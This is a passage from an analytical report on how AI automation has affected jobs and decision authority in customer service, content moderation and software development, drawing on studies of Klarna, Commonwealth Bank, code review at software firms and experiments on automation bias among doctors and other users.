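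Platforms also automated for reasons that apply less to a benefits office. No workforce could read hundreds of billions of posts, and a wrongly removed post is easy to restore. A benefits office has far fewer cases, and a family that misses a month's rent may not recover when the office corrects its mistake. Facebook automated 81% of ordinary removals but kept people on the cases that most resemble a benefits claim, where someone makes a formal legal allegation and expects an answer. Users sent it about 654,000 notices of allegedly illegal content in the first half of 2025, and people reviewed all of them except duplicates, to which Meta applied the earlier human decision. Facebook's handling of these notices is therefore a better guide than the 81% figure to whether benefits decisions will be automated.

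Moderation is more useful for predicting what form delegation takes. If benefits offices follow the same pattern, they will automate duplicates, clear-cut cases and minor penalties first, and leave disputes that depend on context to people. In hiring, the closest equivalent to the moderators' review queue is a list of applications ranked by software. If a recruiter reads only the top 20, a count of her decisions will miss the software's part, as it does for traders who choose from a list picked by software.

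## Customer service: replacement announced, reversed and resumed

Companies mostly keep their customer-service records private, so customer service has no equivalent of the EU's database of moderation decisions. The evidence comes from company and union announcements, plus a few studies by researchers who were given access by a company. The announcements sometimes conflict, even when they come from the same company. Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that AI would replace 45 support workers, withdrew the plan a month later, and cut more than 1,000 other jobs the following year.

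### From phone menu to closed case

Suppose a woman orders boots online and they arrive in the wrong size. With a phone menu, she presses 2 for returns and waits for a person, so the software only chooses the queue. A scripted chatbot does more, matching her question to a stored answer or a fixed list of actions. If that fails, she reaches a support agent, which in customer service usually means a person.

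A newer kind of AI reads the conversation and drafts a reply, which the agent can send, rewrite or ignore. The most automated systems work without an agent. They look up the order, apply the shop's returns policy, issue the refund and close the case.

Companies often combine these layers. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's shopping site Taobao handled complaints in early 2024. A chatbot looked up the customer's orders and suggested solutions from a predefined set. Customers it couldn't help could go on to a human agent, and some of those agents had an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution. One complaint could pass through a scripted chatbot, generative AI and a person, so it isn't obvious whether to count it as automated.

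### What "resolved without a human" counts

When a company reports resolving 70% of cases without a human, it may mean only that 70% of customers never reached its staff. Suppose 1,000 people write to a shop's chatbot and 300 of them get through to an agent. Of the other 700, 200 write again within three days about the same problem, and 100 give up with their problem unsolved. The shop can report that its chatbot resolved 70% of cases, although it solved only 400 problems, or 40%.

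Subtracting the repeat contacts lowers the figure to 50%. That still counts the 100 customers who gave up as successes, because they didn't write again. The shop could raise its reported rate by hiding the button that connects customers to a person.

Alibaba considers its agents to have solved a problem if the customer doesn't come back with the same issue within three days. In Ni and colleagues' data, 38% came back, and all of them had already talked to a human agent. Some may only have been checking on a refund, but a finished conversation is clearly weak evidence of a solved problem, whether a human or an AI handled it.

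The result of Alibaba's own trial also depended on the measure. For four weeks from January 2024, the company gave the AI assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen agents out of 5,940 with less than a year's experience. Those agents identified the customer's problem 8.2% faster, and their average rating rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Ratings alone would have suggested a small improvement in service, but the share of customers who came back, a sign that their problems had not stayed solved, did not change significantly. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the trial ended, before three-day figures for the last conversations could be collected.

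### AI advice and the value of experience

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) covers 5,172 agents who answered technical questions for a large American software company. The company rolled out an AI tool to them, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, about two years before ChatGPT. It could not give everyone access at once because only two people ran the training sessions and the budget limited the number of licences. In an average team, 5% of agents had access in October 2020 and about 70% in January 2021.

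This staggered rollout allowed the same kind of comparison that Feigenbaum and Gross made between cities that had switched to dial telephones and cities that hadn't yet. Agents with the AI resolved 2.5 chats an hour and agents who never had it resolved 1.7, but this 47% gap exaggerates the benefit because the agents who got access were already faster. After adjusting for this and for experience, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the gain at 0.3 chats an hour, or 15%.

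The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. This is probably because the AI's developers trained it to favour replies like those of the company's best agents, so it mostly taught novices what the best agents already knew. Agents with two months' experience who used the AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not use it.

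The best agents' conversations got slightly worse. Ni and colleagues found the same on Taobao, where top performers who used the assistant replied more slowly later in the chat, and more of their customers contacted support again. Taobao's agents handle several chats at once, and the assistant may have disrupted how the best ones divided their attention.

Neither study measured the effect on employment, but the productivity figure can be used to estimate it roughly. If each agent resolves 15% more chats and the number of chats stays the same, the company needs 13% fewer agent hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre agents leave every year, or about 5% a month. By not replacing those who leave, a company could therefore reduce its number of agents by 13% in less than three months without layoffs, and outsiders might not notice.

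### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made perhaps the best-known claim about AI in customer service. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also claimed that customers were as satisfied as before, according to heise online's *Because of AI*. GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports that Klarna's chief executive raised the figure to 853 in November 2025 and put the savings at $60 million.

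Klarna presumably calculated the figures of 700 and 853 by dividing the number of chats the AI handled by the number an average agent handles. Neither is a count of people who lost their jobs. This calculation overstates the AI's share of the work if the AI gets the easy questions. Suppose half of all customers ask when a payment is due, which takes an agent four minutes, and half dispute a charge, which takes twenty. If the AI answers all the questions about due dates, it handles half of the chats but only a sixth of the work.

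Klarna's headcount is firmer evidence of job losses, though not of their cause. By late 2024 the company had not hired for about a year, and its staff had shrunk by around 22% to 3,500, according to heise online. At the end of 2025, headcount was 49% lower than in late 2022, while revenue had more than doubled, according to Klarna's results. But these figures cover the whole company, not just customer service, and the decline began more than a year before Klarna announced what the assistant could do. The figures probably also exclude support agents who work for subcontractors.

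Klarna rehired some human support staff after replacing them with chatbots, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Its total headcount kept falling, and a company can rehire some agents while still employing far fewer than before. The rehiring therefore does not prove that the experiment failed, although people often cite it as proof. In December 2024 Klarna's chief executive was still arguing that AI could ultimately replace all jobs, according to Fortune (2024).

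Klarna now also wants to automate the customer's side of service. In a November press release, *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that handles chores such as returns. If many shoppers use such assistants, fewer may give up on a complaint, because the assistant can do the waiting for them. Companies that rely on people giving up would then have to pay more refunds or make their own systems stricter about granting them.

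### Salesforce

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said on a podcast in September 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI was answering many of its customers. His statement is more useful than Klarna's because it counts support staff specifically. It still doesn't show how many people lost their jobs, because Salesforce said it had moved hundreds to other work. Salesforce also sells this AI to other companies, so Benioff had a commercial reason to make the cut sound large and to attribute it to AI.

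### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports that the bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

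Both accounts could be true, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the total number of calls grows by more than that. But the bank's own figure doesn't seem to justify 45 redundancies. Divided among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine per person per working day. Unless each call kept an agent busy for most of an hour, answering them would have taken far fewer than 45 people.

The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). It told Information Age that its assessment of the roles had been an "error", and it let the 45 workers choose to stay or to leave with a payment. This well-known reversal affected less than 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre staff at the time.

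The bank cut many more jobs in 2026, mostly outside the call centre. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports about 300 cuts early in the year, mainly in technology, then 176 technology and engineering roles in July and another 172 technology roles in September. The union counts more than 1,000 cuts for the year. The bank says more than 500 of the people affected moved to other roles there, so perhaps half of those affected lost their jobs at the bank.

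The other large Australian banks made similar cuts. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that the four biggest had cut or planned to cut about 6,000 jobs since September 2025. ANZ accounted for 3,500 of these in a year when its profit rose by 23%. NAB announced 1,500 before Christmas, including jobs in technology, risk and compliance, then postponed the cuts until late January. The union blames both AI and the transfer of work abroad, but none of these totals shows how many cuts are due to each.

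### Outsourced agents in the Philippines and India

Displacement in customer service may appear abroad before it appears in the customers' own country. Of the agents Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, 89% worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines, and some worked for subcontractors. If the software company that used these agents needed fewer of them, it could buy fewer hours from a subcontractor in Manila, and American employment figures would hardly change.

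Shares in Teleperformance, the world's largest call-centre operator, fell after Klarna's announcement in February 2024 and had not recovered by the end of the year, according to heise online. The fall suggests that investors expected AI to replace call-centre agents, but it is not evidence of how many agents Teleperformance went on to employ.

AI can also increase outsourcing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI advice made agents' English more fluent, especially outside the United States, and helped new agents learn the job faster. Both effects make it easier to move support work to a cheaper country. If an American company moves 1,000 support jobs to Manila and AI allows 700 people to do the work, Philippine employment rises by 700 even though 300 jobs have disappeared overall.

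Total call-centre employment in the Philippines or India could therefore have grown in 2025 and 2026 while AI was displacing agents. A fall would be easier to interpret, but it could still mean that a big client had moved its contract elsewhere. A better measure would be the total hours human agents spend on one company's customers, across every country where it has agents.

The two causes are hard to tell apart at Commonwealth Bank. Information Age reported that in 2025 the bank was hiring more than 100 software engineers in India after dismissing hundreds of workers in Australia. In July 2026 the union accused the bank of advertising jobs in India similar to the ones it had just cut, which the bank denied. Ed Husic, who chairs the parliamentary committee on banking, has criticised the banks for sending work abroad while earning healthy profits.

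### Who decides when the system answers

Support agents never had much authority to make decisions. On Taobao they could look up approved replies and standard procedures for each kind of problem, and Ni and colleagues note that agents had to contact sellers or internal systems for approval of the solutions they proposed. An AI that takes over this work makes many decisions, but managers still set the rules.

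Managers can exercise that power through refund limits and escalation rules, which specify when a case must go to a person. If a shop let its AI refund up to $50, the AI could handle a man's $40 scarf itself but would have to pass the woman with $120 boots to a human agent.

If the AI decides which cases to pass on to human agents, managers will rarely see the ones it wrongly marks as resolved. Customers may also lose the flexibility of a human agent, who can sometimes bend a rule for someone with a good reason.

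A company may have to pay if its automated system gives a wrong answer. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

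In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

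The ruling stops a company from blaming its software for a careless mistake, which gives managers a reason to supervise the software's answers to customers. But the incentive is small, since the decision came 15 months after Moffatt first applied, over a sum that most people would probably have given up on. Access to a person didn't prevent the mistake. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the death and asked how large the discount would be, and there is no evidence that the representative mentioned the ban on later claims.

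### Announcements, reversals and headcounts as forecasts

The reversals were the worst predictor of what would happen in other office work. Commonwealth Bank's reversal in August 2025 showed that it had misjudged one team's workload, and it was reasonable to conclude that the bank had overestimated its voice bot. Over the next 15 months, the four big banks cut or planned to cut about 6,000 jobs. AI may have caused only some of these losses, but they would still have surprised anyone who took the reversal as a sign that AI was not yet a threat to bank staff. Commonwealth Bank's mistake came out only because a union challenged the decision, so similar mistakes at companies without a strong union may never become public.

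Company announcements predicted the direction of staffing changes better than the details. Klarna said it would need fewer people, and it now employs far fewer. But its figure of "the work of 853 agents" can't be converted into a number of lost jobs, let alone used to forecast losses among accountants or lawyers. Commonwealth Bank was wrong about the 45 roles it named and did not indicate that most of the cuts would be among technology staff.

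Of the three, employment data are the best for judging how many jobs have been lost, but they arrive late and rarely show the cause. Companywide figures don't show which departments shrank and usually leave out subcontractors. Payroll records for young workers in exposed occupations avoid some of these problems, but they also leave out subcontractors.

Customer service may not even have come first. Commonwealth Bank had already dismissed hundreds of Australian workers and begun hiring software engineers in India before it announced the voice bot in July 2025. Anyone watching its call centre for a warning about its technology jobs would have been warned too late.

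## Software development: the first sector to hand long tasks to AI agents

By June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, software developers had AI that completed their lines of code. Four years later, a developer could give an AI agent a whole task in the evening and read the result the next morning. Software is therefore a good place to see what happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it.

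### From suggested lines to overnight runs

To make a website load faster, a developer edits some files and saves the edits as a "commit". She then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the change and merge it into the shared code. From time to time, the team packages the merged changes into a release, the version that users get.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides AI coding tools into three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A synchronous agent writes and edits code with the developer, who can correct it as it works. An asynchronous agent takes a written task, works without supervision and returns a finished pull request. An agent can plan a change, write it, run the project's tests and revise the code until they pass, so the developer doesn't see most of the intermediate choices.

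Autocomplete was already useful. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomised trials at three companies, covering 4,867 developers, and found that those with the tool completed 26% more tasks. The trials were noisy, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes one long agent task. Google's model worked unattended for 11 hours to find and fix whatever made a program of about 205,000 lines slow. The program had nearly 17,000 automated tests. The engineers shipped two of the resulting optimisations and rejected four in review. The run cut the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40%. Google chose this example to promote its own model, so the typical overnight run may well go worse.

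### Writing, reviewing, approving and choosing

In that run the AI wrote the code, but engineers chose the goal, reviewed the results and decided what to ship. Companies usually count only the writing in their announcements. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers still approved that code.

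In October 2026 Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI therefore made only about 12% of changes without human steering or contributions.

The figures for reviewing come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a company that sells customer-support software. The table shows them next to Google's.

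| What is counted | Where and when | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests labelled as AI-authored | He and colleagues' company, April 2026 | About 90% |
| New code generated by AI | Google, April 2026 | 75% |
| Pull requests that no other person reviewed | He and colleagues' company, April 2026 | 32% |
| Code changes with no human steering or contribution | Google DeepMind, October 2026 | About 12% |

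Even the 32% may overstate how much code was added without anyone reading it, because the developer who assigned the task may have read the result before submitting it. None of these figures covers the choice of what to build. A company could automate all its coding while its managers still chose every feature, much as fund managers kept choosing investments after algorithms took over executing the trades.

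### An order to double output

He et al. studied a company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits. The researchers, none of whom worked for the company, had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Developers started using AI in different months, so He and colleagues could make the same kind of staggered comparison as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with support agents. The order in which developers started made little difference. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

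This 2.09-fold rise includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company. When He and colleagues controlled for whatever affected all developers in a given month, the estimate fell to 1.46-fold. Two stricter methods gave smaller gains, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero, though these methods tend to understate an effect that grows with use. The conclusion that AI raised output seems well supported, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

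The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers apparently didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But monthly spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer ones, so companies with mostly old software will probably gain less.

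### The review bottleneck

Pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the share with human review fell over the same period that pull requests grew, the number without a human review rose about ninefold.

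The remaining human review also became less detailed. The share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half were still approved without comment. The median reviewer gave about twice as many silent approvals as before but no more commented reviews. Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading of good code, but much of the increase was probably a formality. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, reviewers kept formal authority over the code but lost some real authority.

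Quality did not visibly drop as review declined. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are crude, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because they miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain years later.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern, though AI explains only part of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI-related projects at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific people. For accounts running fleets of agents, the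 review rate fell below 30%. But these accounts were already reviewed less than others in early 2024, before such agents were in use, at a rate of only about 50%.

### More code than software

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. A comparison within the same year would have been less reliable, because many apparent non-adopters were using AI privately. Other things may also change in a year, so they checked their results by repeating the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI.

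With all three generations of tools, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and 180% more commits. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. The commit and release figures don't cover quite the same tools. Asynchronous agents can't release software, so the researchers estimated no effect on releases for them, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* With autocomplete and synchronous agents alone, commits rose 140% and releases 30%, which is still a large gap.

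Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They put the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at only 0.25. In a simple version with equal weights, the output of a stage is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *X* is the code coming in and *H* is human effort. If *X* and *H* both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but any weights that give people a part produce a ceiling. To raise the ceiling, a company has to add reviewers or let AI do the reviewing as well, as the company that ordered the doubling did.

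The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise in any of them. These data leave out the software that companies write for themselves, which may have improved.

The gap also appears inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

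In October Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole. In late November its chief called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI's help may have increased between the two statements, or it may have made up for slower gains from other sources. Either way, the amount of code AI wrote would not have been enough to determine how much faster the research was going.

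### Young developers as an early warning

If AI makes each developer more productive, companies may hire fewer of them, and beginners would probably be affected first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) looks for this effect in monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll provider. The records cover millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms, and the first version of the study used data through July 2025.

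"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with and divides them into five groups. In the most exposed group, which includes software development and customer service, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 6% from late 2022, while employment of older workers rose by 6–9%. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022.

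The main estimate compares young workers in more and less exposed occupations at the same firm in the same month. This removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a firm's young workers equally, such as a lost contract. Employment in the most exposed occupations still fell 13% relative to the least exposed.

Interest rates are harder to rule out as an explanation. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. A hospital group might have responded by postponing a new booking system while keeping its wards staffed. It would then have hired fewer young programmers but just as many young nurses, and the comparison would wrongly attribute the difference to AI. Technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found the same pattern after excluding technology firms, which weakens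 the overhiring explanation, but other firms may have overhired programmers too.

The timing is also a reason for doubt, because young developers' employment peaked in late 2022, when developers had autocomplete but not agents. A tool that raised its users' output by about a quarter could hardly have caused an immediate nationwide fall. AI is a more plausible cause of the later part of the decline than of its start.

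Attempts to confirm the result have been mixed. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used American résumés and job advertisements and found that firms adopting generative AI reduced junior employment relative to other firms, mainly by hiring less. But in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours. Denmark may differ from the United States, and the Danish data end in 2024, before agents were common. Junior hiring in the United States appears to have fallen, but it is still unknown how much of the fall AI caused.

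Even if AI caused the whole fall in young developers' employment, that fall may not predict the same for older workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge from books and courses, which beginners rely on, than knowledge from experience. If so, the fall is a warning for beginners in other occupations, and experienced developers could keep their jobs for much longer. At the company that ordered its developers to double their output, AI raised output by similar amounts for junior and senior engineers, but He and colleagues did not study whom the company hired, so their results offer little help on this question.

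### Work without automatic tests

An agent can work alone for 11 hours partly because it can run a test suite and find out within minutes whether an edit has broken something. No such test exists for a lawyer's advice or a decision to take a child into care. It may therefore be much longer before agents can handle tasks of that length in law or social work, and the pace of progress in software since 2022 is probably a poor guide to progress in those fields. METR's evidence from Anthropic has a similar limit, since much of it comes from tasks with clear answers.

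Automatic tests may not be enough either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents tried to discover a new technique for training AI. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to run experiments and measure the results. Their best attempts achieved only 15% of the improvement from a technique that human researchers had recently published. This was a single comparison, but it suggests that even in machine learning, agents that write most of the code may still be poor at deciding what to try.

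Software is a better guide to where work piles up in other fields. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong need to verify AI output. These findings are self-reported, and many of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI. But the backlog resembles the queue of pull requests in software, and a single check in science can take months of laboratory work.

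Other offices could respond to such a queue as the software company did, with automated checks and more silent approvals, but they would find it harder to tell whether this had done any damage. The software company could at least count how often its developers undid a change. An immigration office that let AI draft its refusals could count successful appeals, but that count would miss people who were wrongly refused and never appealed.

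## Lost jobs and lost decision authority compared

Software reviewers who approve AI-written code without comment have kept their jobs but lost some of their say over the code. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes a similar change among officials who awarded Dutch student grants. Until the mid-1960s these officials had wide discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for every application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. In 1986 a new law reorganised the service, and clerks who typed in forms replaced them.

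The officials therefore lost their authority some years before their jobs, and a staff list from 1983 would still have shown a department of grant officials.

### A grid of jobs and authority

The grid below sorts the sectors by whether people lost paid work and whether people still settle the outcomes they settled before.

| | People still settle most outcomes | Machines now settle many of them |
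|---|---|---|
| **Paid work mostly kept** | Radiology | Software development; Dutch student grants in the early 1980s |
| **Paid work lost** | Bank counters, telephone exchanges, stock trading, customer service | Translation, content moderation; Dutch student grants after 1986 |

Every cell of the grid has at least one entry, so a sector can lose jobs without losing decision authority, or lose decision authority without losing jobs. The grid can't show how often either happens, because the entries are well-known cases and not a random sample.

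The comparison is easiest for bank counters and telephone exchanges. A teller paid out money under the bank's rules, and an operator connected the number the caller asked for, so hundreds of thousands of jobs could disappear without any important decision passing to a machine. Customer service is similar, because support agents had little authority to lose.

Stock trading is harder to place, since algorithms set the timing, price and size of most orders. It is on the left because fund managers still choose most investments, and a bad choice can lose a pension fund most of the money it put into a company, whereas a badly timed order might cost it a few cents a share. Floor brokers could fairly object to this placement, since their skill lay in timing orders.

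By US headcount alone, translation would have been in the upper right until 2023. It is in the lower right because displacement includes lost pay, and rates fell long before the number of jobs did. Content moderation's placement is also doubtful, because nobody ever read most of the posts that software now checks, so people didn't lose those decisions. But software also makes most removals on Facebook and TikTok, which is work moderators do too, and TikTok now employs far fewer moderators in the EU.

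The placement of software development is the least certain. Experienced developers have mostly kept their jobs, but fewer beginners are employed. At some companies, AI now decides most details of the code, while people still choose the features. If only the choice of features counts as decision authority, software development belongs in the same group as radiology.

### Six parts of authority

The software case is ambiguous because "who decides?" can have several correct answers. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats authority as specific to an action, so a person may be allowed to propose something but not to approve or stop it. For automated work, an observer can check six parts separately. The table applies them to a pension fund's share purchase and to subtitles that a translator post-edits.

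| Part of authority | Share purchase | Post-edited subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Kept. The fund manager chooses the share and the amount. | Kept. The client chooses what to translate. |
| Writing the rule | Moved. The algorithm's designers write it, often at another firm. | Mostly lost. The software learned its patterns from existing text. |
| Deciding the single case | Lost. The algorithm sets each small order. | Shared. The software drafts each line and the translator may change it. |
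| Overriding a decision | Mostly lost. Orders execute too fast. | Weakened. The translator may change any line but has less time for each. |
| Stopping the system | Kept. The trading firm can suspend the algorithm. | Moved. The agency can stop using the software, but the translator can only refuse the job. |
| Understanding it well enough to step in | Weakened. The designers may understand it, but many clients don't. | Kept for the text. The translator can judge any line that she has time to check. |

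Subtitles are better controlled if the only measure is whether a human sees each case. But the pension fund probably has more control over what it cares about, because its manager sets the goal precisely and can check whether the fund got the shares.

The subtitles also show how authority can weaken when it is split between people. The translator reads Czech but can't stop the agency from using the software, and the managers who can stop it may not read Czech. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* counts human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks, and has real power to override the recommendation. A post-editor can inspect the original script, but post-editing rates pay too little for her to make many further checks.

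### How authority fades while the person stays

In the Dutch grants office, officials lost authority through a series of small technical changes. Computers first stored records and printed the officials' decisions. To print decisions from templates, the office had to define standard categories of decision. Once it had those, it could also standardise the assessment and the information it collected from students. Each step left the officials less to judge, even though the early steps seemed to concern only paperwork.

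AI agenda control can also take real authority from managers who keep the formal sign-off, as *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues. Another cause of this loss is that people with little say have less reason to study a decision. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an owner who must give the final say to either a person or an AI. The AI's choices may be closer to what the owner wants, but the person needs a reason to put effort into learning which option is best. An owner who wants that effort is more likely to leave the person in charge and to invest less in making the AI reliable. This suggests that an employee kept to check a very reliable AI may stop looking closely, because she will rarely change the outcome, and miss the rare case in which the AI is wrong.

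### Automation bias

Even people who do look at a machine's answer may accept it despite conflicting evidence, a tendency known as automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this bias can lead people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels for data and corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

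For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. These gaps reflect both the help from good suggestions and the harm from bad ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the results can't be applied directly to a tool in a real clinic because the AI was simulated.

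In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions on their own, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change theirs. Comparing their answers before and after showed that they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

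In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors gave up the right answer in 17 of these cases (35%). They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI, but in only 2 of the other 25. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources themselves, so some may have seen support in a source because the AI had already persuaded them.

Listening to the AI improved these doctors' accuracy on average, even as its answer decided more of the cases. Decisions can therefore improve while doctors lose authority over them.

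In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7% of 560 assessments. This rate is not directly comparable with the 35% for Chanda and colleagues' doctors, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert. Calculated the same way, the doctors' rate would be 17 out of 736, or about 2%. The pathology experts changed their minds for the worse more often than for the better (38 cases against 29).

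Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases, but for half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases had been altered to include errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The flawed advice lowered diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points after adjustment. If it did no harm in the three cases without errors, the loss in the other three averaged about 28 points.

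*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments that tested 1,372 people on reasoning problems. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, compared with having no chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In the experiment with 359 participants, people followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the rejection of wrong advice from 20% to 42%, which means participants still followed most of it.

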